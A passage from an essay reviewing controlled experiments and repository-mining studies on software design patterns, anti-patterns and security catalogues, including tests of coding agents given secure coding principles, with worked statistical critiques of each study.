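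Prior knowledge is a plausible explanation for the mixed results, but Krein and colleagues analysed the moderators only after the disagreement was known. Prior knowledge also wasn't randomly assigned, so the participants who knew patterns may simply have been better programmers, who may cope more easily with unfamiliar structures. Researchers could test the explanation more firmly by teaching Decorator to a random half of a new group, teaching the rest something equally useful, and predicting in advance who will benefit.

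### Naming the patterns in comments

An earlier paper, *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 1997), tested whether it helps to tell people which patterns they are looking at. All participants received programs that contained patterns. Some copies had an additional 10 to 22 lines of comments that named the patterns and marked where they were, so both versions ran the same way.

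The participants were 74 students in Karlsruhe, who worked on paper, and 22 in St Louis, who worked on computers. Each changed two programs, one with the extra comments and one without.

In Karlsruhe, 15 of 38 students with the comments correctly solved the main task in a program for handling tree-shaped data, compared with 7 of 36 without them. The students with comments took longer on average, 58 minutes against 52.2. The researchers argue that this is misleading because students working on paper can finish quickly with a wrong answer. They therefore compared the seven fastest correct solutions from each group, which took 38.6 minutes with comments and 45.4 without. This comparison favors the commented group because it uses the fastest seven of that group's 15 correct solutions but all seven of the other group's, and the difference could still be due to chance. The larger number of correct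 solutions is better evidence that the comments helped.

The Karlsruhe students were about equally accurate on the second program, a telephone directory, with and without the comments, but took 51.5 minutes with them and 57.9 without. In St Louis, the comments cut the time for the tree program from 67.5 to 52.1 minutes. Only one student in each group there solved the directory program, too few to compare the groups. Prechelt, Unger and Schmidt (1997), in *Replication of the first controlled experiment on the usefulness of design patterns*, conclude that the program was probably too difficult for students with so little experience.

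Any extra comment might help, whether or not it names a pattern. Prechelt and colleagues saw no suitable placebo, but they point out that the programs already had thorough comments and that the additions came to only 2% to 5% of the lines. Comments of equal length that described the same structure without pattern names would have come close to a placebo. The experiments support labelling the patterns a program already contains, at least for readers who have studied them, but they are not evidence for adding patterns to a program.

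### Patterns for services

Newer experiments test patterns for web services, which are programs that other programs call over a network. *How Do Microservice API Patterns Impact Understandability?* (Bogner, Wójcik and Zimmermann, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 69 undergraduates extended a service-based system. Students whose version had patterns were 12% more efficient on average, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of three tasks. The researchers who ran the experiment saw no clear evidence that the patterns made the system easier to change.

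For their own experiment, Bogner and colleagues tested six patterns for the messages that services exchange. They had chosen patterns that they expected to make messages easier to understand. Sixty-five students and professionals answered 12 questions online, two for each pattern, and saw the pattern version of one question and the plain version of the other. Each answer received a score,

*s* = *c* × (1 − *t* / *t*ₘₐₓ)

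where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *t* is the time taken, and *t*ₘₐₓ is the longest time anyone took on that question.

Five of the six patterns significantly raised the scores, with four small effects and one medium effect. The medium effect was for Parameter Tree, which arranges related data in a hierarchy, and it came entirely from one of the pattern's two questions. On that question, 67% of people answered correctly with the pattern and 17% without it. On the other, everyone answered correctly in both versions, and people with the pattern were slightly slower.

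The choice of comparison matters here too. For the Error Report pattern, the version without the pattern returned only a numerical code after a failed login, while the pattern version added the words "Login Failed". People did slightly worse on that question with the added words. On the other question for the same pattern, every answer was correct with the pattern, compared with 83% without it.

The score can also rise when accuracy falls. One question tested API Gateway, a single entry point for all the services behind it. Correct answers fell from 97% without the pattern to 80% with it, but people answered about 13 seconds faster, so the average score went up slightly. A company that cares more about accuracy than speed would conclude that the pattern made things worse.

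Years of professional experience did not predict who did well. Students did somewhat worse than others on the pattern questions but not on the plain ones, which is consistent with patterns requiring some prior knowledge. But this difference would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of factors the researchers tested. Familiarity with these particular patterns was only slightly more useful on the pattern questions than on the plain ones. The evidence that prior knowledge moderates the effect of patterns still comes mainly from the experiments with Decorator.

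### Small programs and the value of flexibility

Supporters of patterns can object that an afternoon's experiment on 400 lines of code includes the effort of understanding a pattern but misses most of its benefit. Flexibility helps when someone needs a change that nobody foresaw, possibly years later and in a program a thousand times larger. Bogner and colleagues similarly note that their participants met each pattern only once, whereas people who work on a system for months would get used to its patterns and no longer need that extra effort.

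The objection is fair, but a large program doesn't necessarily favour patterns. It also contains more unused flexibility, which every newcomer has to read through. Vokáč and colleagues expect program size to change the size of the effects but probably not their direction. They have no data on this and acknowledge that patterns may interact in large programs in ways that a small one cannot reveal.

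The stock ticker does allow a rough calculation, because its second task required the flexibility that Observer provides. In the original experiment, trained engineers using Observer took 3.8 minutes longer on the ordinary change but saved about 6.1 minutes when the program had to add displays while running. Let *q* be the probability that someone will eventually need this feature. If there is one ordinary change, the pattern saves time overall when 6.1*q* is greater than 3.8, which means *q* must be above about 0.62. Untrained engineers took 28.1 minutes longer on the ordinary change, which no value of *q* would offset. But they probably spent much of that extra time working out how Observer functions, which they would only need to do once, so later changes should take less extra time.

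In the 2004 replication, trained participants were faster with Observer on both tasks, so they faced no trade-off. The calculation also does not transfer to large systems, because adding the missing feature took a few minutes in a small program but might require changes in hundreds of places in a large one.

The experiments can therefore show whether programmers who are new to some code make a given change faster and more correctly with one design or the other. They cannot show which design costs less over ten years. They also leave out changes by a program's original designers, who already know why it is designed as it is. Data from real code repositories cover longer periods but lack random assignment. A test closer to real maintenance would have separate teams maintain the two versions of a realistic system for months, making changes chosen by people who don't know that two versions exist.

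### What 611 papers could settle

Few researchers have run experiments on design patterns. *What Do We Know About the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?* (Zhang and Budgen, 2012) is a mapping study, a systematic search to establish what research exists, and it covers studies of the Gang of Four's 23 patterns up to the end of 2009. Budgen reports that they found 611 papers on design patterns but only 11 experiments, to which they added seven reports of practical experience. Only Composite, Observer and Visitor featured in more than half of the experiments. In his doctoral thesis on the same research, *An Empirical Assessment of the Software Design Pattern Concept*, Zhang (2011) counts 17 patterns that had been studied empirically, which leaves six with no such evidence.

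The evidence supported some cautious advice about the three best-studied patterns. Composite caused few problems for people who understood recursion, the technique of defining something in terms of smaller copies of itself. Observer also caused few problems, apart from a risk of overcomplicated designs. Visitor was hard to learn but might help with maintenance when people used it well. These conclusions draw on experience reports as well as experiments.

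Budgen thinks patterns probably help experienced users exchange design knowledge, but pose hazards for learners. He considers it unanswered whether patterns lead to designs that are easier to understand and maintain. Most of the experiments tested maintenance and gave little if any support for a benefit, but they did not show that patterns are useless.

Later reviewers reached similar conclusions. Riaz, Breaux and Williams (2015), in *How have we evaluated software pattern application?*, still describe the evidence on how well patterns help to solve problems as limited. Bogner and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies published between 2000 and 2018, which attributed the conflicting results to differences in what researchers had set out to test and how they had measured quality. These differences make the results difficult to combine. Krein and colleagues could pool data from 126 people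 because earlier experimenters had reused the same programs and tasks.

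## Whether a catalogue helps the people who use it

In the maintenance experiments, researchers chose the patterns and built them into the programs. Readers of a catalogue have to find a suitable entry, judge whether it fits and adapt it to their own system. The catalogue helps only if they do this well enough to end up with a safer design than they would have produced without it. The closest tests come from security engineering. Even there, Shostack, Smith and colleagues found little data, in a seminar report, on how much the field's principles and methods improve the systems people build.

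### Student teams designing a bank

Supporters of security patterns often claim that the patterns help designers who have little security expertise. Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen (2015) tested this in *Do security patterns really help designers?* They had 32 teams of master's students design a realistically sized banking system for a software architecture course, some with security patterns and some without. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups in the security of the designs or the productivity of the teams, although the teams preferred to work with patterns.

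A study of 32 teams can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 16 teams had patterns and 16 did not, and let *d* be the true difference between the average security scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is about 2.8 times the standard error, so the smallest effect it can reliably detect is

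*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 1.0

An effect of that size is very large. It would put the average team with patterns ahead of about 84% of the teams without them. If patterns had helped by half a standard deviation, the average team with patterns would have been ahead of 69% of the teams without them, and the study would have failed to detect the effect about 70% of the time. It would have been just as likely to miss harm of the same size. The result makes a huge benefit unlikely, but a smaller benefit that would easily justify the time spent reading a catalogue is still possible.

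Perhaps the students had trouble choosing among the patterns. Yskout's doctoral thesis, *Connecting Security Requirements and Software Architecture with Patterns*, argues that enough security patterns exist but that they need better organisation. An experiment by the same group, *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012), tested whether organising the patterns with extra annotations in the documentation helped ninety master's students strengthen a software architecture. With annotations, the students had fewer alternatives to consider, which is useful only if the right pattern is still among them. They took just as long to choose.

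### Favourable results and their comparators

Patterns did better in an experiment on database design, *Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)* (2012). Participants specified who may see or change which tables, columns and rows. One group used a pattern-based method, and the other wrote the rules directly in SQL, the standard database language, with an Oracle security feature. The pattern group was more accurate and took less time.

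However, besides providing a catalogue, the method guided designers, checked that their design followed the organisation's security policy and generated the database structure from that design. Any of these could explain the gain. The researchers say only that patterns in general may have similar benefits, and that this needs further study.

*Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns* (Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues, 2016) compared tactics, which are general design moves such as limiting access, with patterns, which describe solutions in more detail. Forty undergraduates analysed and modified the design of a tsunami alert system. Students using patterns averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they dealt with threats, while students using tactics averaged 1.9.

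Earlier studies of professionals had found the opposite. Pedraza-García and colleagues suggest that novices benefit more from detailed advice than from high-level concepts. This explanation is plausible because professionals can fill in the details of a tactic from experience, but it rests on a comparison between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. The experiment also compared two complete methods, each with its own procedure. It supports giving novices patterns instead of tactics, but it doesn't show whether either is better than no advice.

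These results are hard to combine because the researchers measured different things: the number of alternatives considered, the accuracy of access rules, and a score for handling threats. Riaz and colleagues found the same problem in 30 studies, including six replications, of people applying software patterns. The studies used 31 measures for ten qualities. Even the most common measure, the time to complete a task, appeared in only half the studies. Sixteen studies dealt with maintenance, and only four evaluated architectural patterns, the kind that CSIRO's agent catalogue offers.

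Riaz and colleagues also found that researchers using qualitative measures reported no steps against bias 27% of the time. This is a particular concern in security, where the outcome is often an expert's opinion of a design. An assessor who recognises a well-known pattern may rate the design higher because of it.

### Threat catalogues in air traffic control

Security analysts also use catalogues that list threats and the measures against them, called controls. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) examines how people use these catalogues in air traffic management. The study began with interviews of 20 experts from a European research programme, who had an average of 17.5 years of work experience. Some wanted to start from a catalogue, but more senior experts tended to prefer opening it after brainstorming,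 to check that they had forgotten nothing.

The researchers then ran experiments with 18 students, who worked in pairs, and 15 professionals, who worked alone. Participants had two days to find threats and controls for a remote control tower, where controllers manage one or more airports through cameras and other sensors. Some used a 155-page catalogue written for air traffic management, with 32 threats and 51 controls. Others used a general catalogue from the German government's information security office, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls on about 2,500 pages. Five of the professionals had no catalogue.

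Independent industry experts scored the results from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant that the threats or controls were not specific to the scenario, and 5 meant that the threats were significant and the controls effective.

| Participants | Catalogue | Results scored | Average for threats | Average for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Air traffic | 5 pairs | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Students | General | 4 pairs | 3.08 | 3.58 |
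| Professionals with security knowledge | Either one | 4 people | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Professionals with security knowledge | None | 5 people | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Professionals without security knowledge | Either one | 6 people | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Professionals who already knew about security did much better with a catalogue, by 1.3 points for threats and almost one point for controls. Both differences were statistically significant, but one group had four people and the other had five, so one or two unusually good analysts could have produced them.

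The students' results hardly depended on which catalogue they had. Those with the air traffic catalogue did slightly better on threats and those with the general one did slightly better on controls, but neither difference was significant. Students still rated the air traffic catalogue as more useful. Labunets and colleagues pooled the professionals' results across the two catalogues, so we can't tell from these figures whether professionals do better with a specialised one.

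The experiments cannot show whether novices gained anything from having a catalogue, because every student and every professional without security knowledge had one. Labunets and colleagues find it encouraging that students could carry out the analysis with either catalogue, but the students might have done equally well without one. The students' scores also cannot serve as a benchmark for the professionals, because the assessors expected more of the professionals.

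*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reported that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without them. If this holds, catalogues would help companies that cannot find security experts. But the 2023 paper, which appears to analyse the same professionals, found the comparison inconclusive.

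The later reading is sounder. Non-experts with a catalogue averaged 2.5 and security experts without one averaged 2.8, for both threats and controls. An ordinary significance test found no difference, but with so few people it could have missed a large advantage for the experts. Labunets and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin. The data could not rule out a gap larger than their margin of 0.7 points. Even a positive result would have been modest, because 0.7 points is most of the distance between "fair" and "good". They based the margin on the usual spread of answers in other studies with five-point scales, not on how much a worse analysis would matter to an airport.

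### Coding agents given security principles

A coding agent can also read a catalogue. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave published security principles to three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. All three ran on the same language model, Qwen3.6, so they are not fully independent of one another. The agents wrote Python code for tasks that each risked a particular type of vulnerability. The researchers ran each task five times with each kind of guidance, and counted a failure when the code worked but did not pass its security tests.

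| Guidance in the agent's instructions | Runs with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles, chosen by hand | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for the class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the individual task | 6.9% |

Neither the full catalogue nor the relevant principles alone had a measurable effect. Small benefits are still possible, but the full catalogue did barely better than a one-line reminder. Gaps in the catalogue explain only part of the weak result, because an OWASP principle directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 tasks.

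The agents apparently had more trouble applying the principles than finding them. In the table, choosing the relevant principles for them lowered the failure rate by less than one percentage point compared with giving them the whole list. Restating the principle to specify when it applied and what had to be true in that situation lowered the rate by a further 6.6 points. In practice, though, an agent would also have to find the restated principle. Here the researchers supplied it, knowing which type of vulnerability to expect.

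Entries can also be too specific. Guo and colleagues asked the agents to write a note after fixing a vulnerability. On variants of the same task, the note cut failures from 36.7% to 13.9%. On other tasks with the same type of vulnerability, the failure rate fell from 18.3% to 13.9%, which could be due to chance. Nearly half of the notes mentioned functions or data fields that belonged only to the original task.

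PRECEPT, the system the researchers built, looks for a level between these extremes. It starts with published principles and revises them after the agent fails, keeping a revision if new runs suggest that it helps without breaking working code. One principle concerned redirects, which send a web user to another page. Given the published wording, an agent wrote code that would redirect users anywhere. After a revision, the agent added a check, but it let through addresses that began with two slashes and led to an attacker's site. A further revision addressed that gap.

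On kinds of task the system had not seen during these revisions, the share of working code that passed the security tests rose from about 80% without a library to between 97.1% and 98.5%. The share of code that was both working and secure was 7.0 to 8.1 percentage points higher with the revised principles than with the published ones. This is the strongest evidence so far that a catalogue can help its reader, but this catalogue had been revised based on that reader's own mistakes. The tests also cover only known attacks on small programming tasks.

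Examples in nearby code can have a similar effect. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents write more secure code when the surrounding code already deals with vulnerabilities relevant to their task, even if nobody tells them to copy it. Examples that deal with irrelevant vulnerabilities make little difference. Agents also copy insecure code, and in C and C++ projects an instruction to follow existing conventions widens the security gap between code written in good and bad surroundings. Illustrating an anti-pattern with working insecure code may therefore be unwise if agents will read the catalogue, although the research covered neighbouring code rather than catalogue entries.

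Comparable experiments on people who build AI agents, in which only one group gets a catalogue of agent safeguards, are hard to find.

### How a catalogue could help or harm

A catalogue's most obvious benefit is helping people find threats and solutions they don't know about. Structure seems to make this easier. The air traffic catalogue linked each threat to its controls, and one user described finding the controls as "really a mechanical task". A professional who had no catalogue watched colleagues use the general one and thought they were "lost in the pages". *An Advanced Approach for Choosing Security Patterns and Checking their Implementation* (2020) reports an experiment with 24 participants in which a guided analysis of threats made it easier to choose security patterns and made participants more effective at security testing. But easier searching did not clearly improve the students'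 work in air traffic control, and it made little difference for the coding agents.

There is somewhat better evidence that a catalogue helps people check their work. Professionals with security knowledge did better with a catalogue, and experts in the interviews said they would use one to look for gaps in their own analysis. These results are consistent, but the experiment by Labunets and colleagues did not separate using a catalogue to check ideas from using it to find them, so a professional may have opened the catalogue before having any ideas to check. Some of the security experts also complained that the entries were too generic.

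A catalogue may also help people by giving them a shared vocabulary. Participants in air traffic control valued a shared vocabulary whichever catalogue they had, and those with no catalogue valued it most. None of the experiments measured whether people understood one another better. A researcher could test this by giving one team's analysis to another team, with and without common terms, and counting the misunderstandings. But names alone may not be enough. *Security Patterns 2.0* (Van den Berghe, Yskout and Joosen, 2018) proposes describing patterns with standard building blocks in a modelling language so that designers can communicate them unambiguously.

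But a catalogue could also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. A team might work through every threat in the catalogue and stop there. If the list concentrates on prompt injection, for example, the builders of an email assistant might overlook the possibility that it sends the wrong file with no attacker involved. The evidence for this is thin. The professional who watched colleagues struggle with the general catalogue said that they kept returning to the same two or three items, and a user of the air traffic catalogue felt able to produce enough after reading little more than the titles. Anchoring could explain both remarks, but so could fatigue or a badly organised catalogue. A better test would count the serious threats each group found that were not in the catalogue. Labunets and colleagues chose not to count threats, because participants could have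 copied irrelevant ones from the lists.

A reader can also choose an entry that doesn't fit, or apply a suitable one too strictly. Guo and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a preliminary run that started with principles written by a language model. The agent did worse than with no guidance because it learned to reject valid input.

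## Patterns, anti-patterns and defects in code repositories

Experiments with patterns and catalogues last a few hours or days. A code repository can cover years of work on a real program, because it stores every version of the code along with who changed it, when, and often why. Researchers mine these records for regularities, such as whether code with a certain pattern needs more bug fixes than other code. Code with anti-patterns usually needs more, but developers don't assign patterns to code at random, and the large, difficult parts of a program tend to have more of both patterns and bugs.

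### Five patterns in a commercial program

Marek Vokáč, who also led the 2004 replication of the maintenance experiment, studied SuperOffice CRM5 for his doctoral thesis, *On the practical use of Software Design Patterns* (Vokáč, 2004). Companies use the program to track customers and sales. It had about 500,000 lines of C++ and ran at 11,000 customer sites. Vokáč had worked on it as a senior developer, and the company gave him the program's code history and database of reported bugs.

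His study had three steps, which are typical of this kind of research.

1. Find the patterns. Vokáč described the structure of five patterns in terms of classes, the units of code that define a program's objects. Software then searched a weekly snapshot of the code for groups of classes that fitted a description.
2. Find the bug fixes. Developers made 5,181 changes in 153 weeks, and 1,619 of them corrected a defect. Vokáč identified these from links to the bug database and, where there was no link, from the developers' comments.
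3. Compare the rates. For each class in each week, he recorded whether anyone had corrected a defect in it, which patterns it belonged to and how long it was. This gave him 236,876 observations.

To separate the effect of a pattern from the effect of size, he used logistic regression. With a single pattern, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*P* + *β*₂*K* + *β*₃*W*

Here *p* is the probability that a class needs a correction in a given week, *P* is 1 if the class belongs to the pattern and 0 otherwise, *K* is its size in thousands of lines, and *W* is the week number. The odds ratio *e*^*β*₁ compares the odds of a correction for a class in the pattern with the odds for a class of the same size outside it. Only about 7 in 1,000 observations included a correction, so this odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates.

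| Pattern | Purpose | Odds ratio, first model | Odds ratio, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Method | Leaves the choice of which object to create to a dedicated method | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Template Method | Fixes the outline of a procedure but leaves its steps replaceable | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Decorator | Adds functions in layers | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Observer | Notifies subscribers of changes | 1.53 | 1.55 |
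| Singleton | Ensures that a class has exactly one object | 2.69 | 1.35 |

*Defect frequency and design patterns* (2004), Vokáč's journal article on this work, reports defect rates ranging from 63% of the average (Factory Method) to 154% (Observer). Both estimates for Decorator and the final one for Singleton could be due to chance.

The figure for Singleton is also the least stable. It rose to 4.30 in an intermediate model that treated combinations of patterns separately. In the final model the effect depends on class size, with an odds ratio of 1.75 for a class of 100 lines and almost 18 for one of 1,000 lines. This is partly because seven small, carefully designed classes that control the state of the user interface rarely needed fixing. Classes that were only Singletons made up 1.4% of the observations, the equivalent of about 22 classes, so a few unusual ones could change the result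 greatly.

Vokáč treated the weekly records of each class as independent. A class that has defects one week will probably have them the next, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger than he calculated.

Developers use Observer where many parts of a program depend on one another, so he suggests treating it as a sign that the code needs an expert's attention and doesn't conclude that it causes bugs. A manager can use the association to decide which code to inspect without knowing its cause. But the odds ratio doesn't measure how the same code would have fared without Observer, which someone deciding whether to build with it needs to know.

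### Anti-patterns and bug fixes

*An exploratory study of the impact of antipatterns* (Khomh, Di Penta and colleagues, 2011) searched 54 releases of four Java programs for 13 anti-patterns. These included the Blob, another name for the God object; the LazyClass, which does too little; and the MessageChain, which relies on a long chain of calls through other classes. For each release, the study checked whether each class needed at least one bug fix before the next release.

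Classes with an anti-pattern were more likely to need a fix in every release the researchers could test, with odds ratios from 1.32 to 31.29. The researchers describe these figures as ratios of proportions, which exaggerates the larger effects. For example, if 5% of the other classes needed a fix, an odds ratio of 31.29 would mean that 62% of the classes with an anti-pattern did, which is about 12 times the proportion.

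The category was also very broad. In every release, at least 45% of classes had an anti-pattern, and in some releases 80% did. In Eclipse, a programming environment and the largest of the four programs, about half of all classes were LazyClasses. When Khomh and colleagues examined each anti-pattern separately, only MessageChain was associated with more faults in at least three quarters of the releases of more than one program. The Blob did not meet that threshold in any program, perhaps because it was uncommon.

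A larger study, *On the Diffuseness and the Impact on Maintainability of Code Smells* (Palomba, Bavota and colleagues, 2018), examined 395 releases of 30 open-source Java programs. Code smells are smaller signs of bad design than anti-patterns, although researchers often use the two terms for the same things. The median class with a smell had nine bug fixes between releases, compared with three for the median class without one. For classes with three smells, the median was 12.

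Some of those bugs could have been there before the smell, so Palomba and colleagues traced each bug to the change that had probably introduced it, by finding the last edit to the lines that the fix altered. When they counted only bugs introduced after the smell, the medians were nine and two. The smell usually came first, but this doesn't rule out a common cause, because most smelly classes had their smells since they were created.

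Smaller studies had produced conflicting results. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, list 13 studies published up to 2011. In two of them, designs without a God Class did better than designs with one. In another, God Classes changed less often and had fewer defects than other classes. Sjøberg and colleagues found no clear indication that any of the smells was harmful, and note that the earlier researchers had measured different outcomes.

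### How size can create a difference

Suppose a program has 1,500 files and a pattern that has no effect on bugs. Developers use the pattern mostly in large files, and large files have more bugs.

| Files | With the pattern | Of these, defective | Without the pattern | Of these, defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Large | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
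| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

Someone who looks only at the bottom row will see 34% against 13%, an odds ratio of about 3.4. Among files of similar size, the odds ratio is exactly 1. The difference appears because 80% of the files with the pattern are large, compared with 10% of the others. Giving both groups the program's overall mix of 1,000 small and 500 large files removes it:

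(1,000 × 10% + 500 × 40%) / 1,500 = 20%

The result is the same with or without the pattern. Many of the odds ratios in mining studies are 3.4 or lower, so researchers who ignore file size cannot separate the effect of a harmful design from the effect of a long file.

Many anti-patterns are defined partly by large class size, so Khomh and colleagues made a comparison within the largest quarter of classes, between those that had one of three size-related anti-patterns and those that had no anti-pattern. In 16 of the 25 releases where they could calculate it, the odds ratio for faults was clearly above 1, but few of the differences were statistically significant. They conclude that size alone doesn't explain the faults. The evidence for this is weak, partly because classes in the largest quarter of a program still vary widely in length.

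When Palomba and colleagues put smells and size into one model, the odds ratio for having a smell was 1.74 but not statistically significant, and only the combination of smell and size was significant. They also sorted classes into small, medium and large, and still found more bug fixes in classes with smells. However, they seem to have set the size boundaries separately for classes with and without smells. If so, a "small" class with smells could be longer than a "small" class without them, and the comparison would not remove the effect of size.

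Sjøberg and colleagues had unusually good data on this question. Four companies had each built a web-based information system to the same specification, for between €18,000 and €61,000. Years later, all four systems needed the same changes. The researchers hired six professional developers, who each made the changes to two of the systems over three to four weeks. Software recorded how many seconds they spent on each file. The developers modified 298 files, and those with at least one code smell were on average twice as long as the others.

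The table shows how the link between maintenance time and three of the 12 smells changed as the researchers accounted for more factors. A positive number means that files with more of the smell took longer to maintain. Feature Envy is code that uses another class more than its own, and Refused Bequest is a class that overrides most of what it inherits.

| Factors in the model | Feature Envy | God Class | Refused Bequest | Variation in time explained |
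|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, system, first or second round | – | – | – | 15% |
| The same, plus 12 smells | 0.72 | 1.4 | −0.76 | 36% |
| The same, plus file size | 0.37 | 0.71 | −0.81 | 42% |
| The same, plus number of changes | 0.02 | 0.57 | −0.65 | 58% |

In the final model, no smell was associated with significantly more time. Removing all 12 smells left the explained variation at 58%, so they explained no variation beyond file size and the number of changes. Files with Refused Bequest took significantly less time, but this may well be a fluke, because the *p*-value was 0.009 and a strict correction for testing 12 smells would require about 0.004.

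These results concern working time, so they don't directly contradict the studies of bug fixes. Too few defects remained after the work for Sjøberg and colleagues to compare files by defects. But their results show how much of an apparent harm can disappear once researchers account for file length.

### Detectors, difficult problems and decay

A mining study can also go wrong in its first step, detecting the patterns or anti-patterns. Khomh and colleagues used a detector called DECOR. They cite earlier tests on three anti-patterns in which it missed nothing, although only 41% to 87% of what it flagged was genuine. But when Palomba and colleagues ran DECOR on one release of the database Cassandra, it found only one of the eight God Classes they had identified by hand. Two other detectors found three each. Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a God Class. That is also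 a problem, because two studies of the same named anti-pattern may cover different code.

Palomba and colleagues used deliberately loose rules to collect candidates, and two of the researchers checked each candidate by hand. Vokáč also checked his detector's matches and found that 13 of the 290 were wrong. To estimate how much the detector had missed, he and a colleague inspected 125 random classes and found nine that it should have caught.

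Random errors usually make a real difference look smaller, but errors that depend on class size are more dangerous. For example, a rule that flags every class above a certain length does so whether or not the design is bad, and long classes have more bugs anyway.

Even a perfect detector would not show why a developer chose a design. Developers often use patterns for difficult problems, and those problems produce bugs. Some anti-patterns are the best available answer to an awkward requirement. Khomh and colleagues cite a very large class in Eclipse that is the only point of contact with Windows, and splitting it up might make the program worse. Safety patterns would present the same problem. Teams are most likely to give a fixed plan to an assistant that reads strangers' email, so assistants with fixed plans might have more security incidents than those without, even if the plans prevent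 many attacks. A researcher can adjust for file size by counting lines, but few repositories record how difficult or dangerous a task was.

Patterns also decay over years of hurried changes, as developers add unrelated code to a pattern's classes or take shortcuts around it. Software engineers call this "pattern grime". If a detector still recognises the decayed version, bugs caused by the shortcuts count against the pattern. Otherwise, only well-kept examples remain in the count and the pattern looks better than it is. An agent's fixed plan decays in the same way if a developer adds a way to bypass it. The code that writes and locks the plan is still there, so a search would probably count the agent as protected.

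### The dispute over programming languages

Errors in the second step, finding the bug fixes, were central to a dispute about programming languages. In 2014, Baishakhi Ray and three colleagues published a study of 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The projects contained about 1.5 million commits, which are saved sets of changes. The researchers counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". After adjusting for each project's age, size and number of developers and commits, they found that 11 languages had significantly more bug fixes than average (including C++) or significantly fewer (including Haskell and Clojure).

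Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and found many faults. Most of the projects labelled as TypeScript contained no TypeScript, but had translation files whose names also ended in ".ts". Eighteen projects were related to the bitcoin software and shared some commits. The data for V8, which runs JavaScript but is written mostly in C++, consisted largely of JavaScript tests, so fixes to C++ code could count against JavaScript.

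To check the bug labels, Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to judge 400 commits, with three developers reviewing each one. The developers judged that 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. One had been labelled a bug fix because its description mentioned "infix operators", which contains "fix". The error rate was 80% in a collection of PHP examples and 10% in a more orderly project. Such differences can make one language look worse than another even if programs in both are equally reliable.

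The other main objection concerned the number of tests. If 16 languages have no effect and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

Berger and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. After this and their other corrections, only four languages were still significantly associated with bug fixes: C++ with more, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby with fewer.

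Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* that the new analysis had largely confirmed their own. They had called the effects small from the start and warned that other factors might explain them. They also complained that Berger and colleagues had compared results with the 2014 paper instead of the corrected 2017 version, which listed nine languages. They considered the Bonferroni correction too strict, and under a milder one, which limits the expected share of false findings, seven of the nine languages remained significant. As for the 36%, they rechecked 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected and judged ten to be bug fixes after all.

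In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) answered that they had used the data Ray's team sent them, and that the 2017 version differed only in its treatment of TypeScript. They listed 20 problems and said Ray's team had challenged only four of them. They also doubted that anyone could answer the question from GitHub data.

Some of the disagreement is about which significance threshold to use. After the milder correction, the *p*-values for C and Objective-C were 0.017 and 0.013, which are below the 5% threshold that Ray and colleagues applied but above the 1% threshold that Berger and colleagues preferred. The argument about labels remains unresolved. Ray and colleagues checked only 12 commits and had a stake in the answer, but they are right that the published account includes little about the instructions the ten developers received.

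Both sides call the effects small. In the reanalysis, the model's coefficients are 0.16 for C++ and −0.15 for Clojure, which means that C++ projects have about 36% more bug-fixing commits than otherwise similar Clojure projects (*e*^0.31 ≈ 1.36). Berger and colleagues call this difference small because individual projects vary so much that the likely ranges for the two languages mostly overlap. But a company with hundreds of projects would care about an average difference of 36% if the language caused it. The more serious doubt is whether it does, because Berger and colleagues note that bug rates generally fall as a project ages and that some languages have much older projects than others. They also checked how other researchers had cited the 2014 study, and found that 26 of the 30 citations that discussed its results described them as effects of the language.

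### Causal diagrams

Adjusting for more factors doesn't always make a model more accurate. Sjøberg and colleagues adjusted for the number of changes that developers made to each file, because they regarded it as a sign of the quality of the work. But if Feature Envy confuses developers, so that they need several attempts to get a change right, the extra attempts are part of the harm, and adjusting for the number of changes hides that part. The row of the table that adjusts for file size but not for changes would then be the better guide. Its figure for Feature Envy is still positive, but it isn't statistically significant after a correction for 12 tests.

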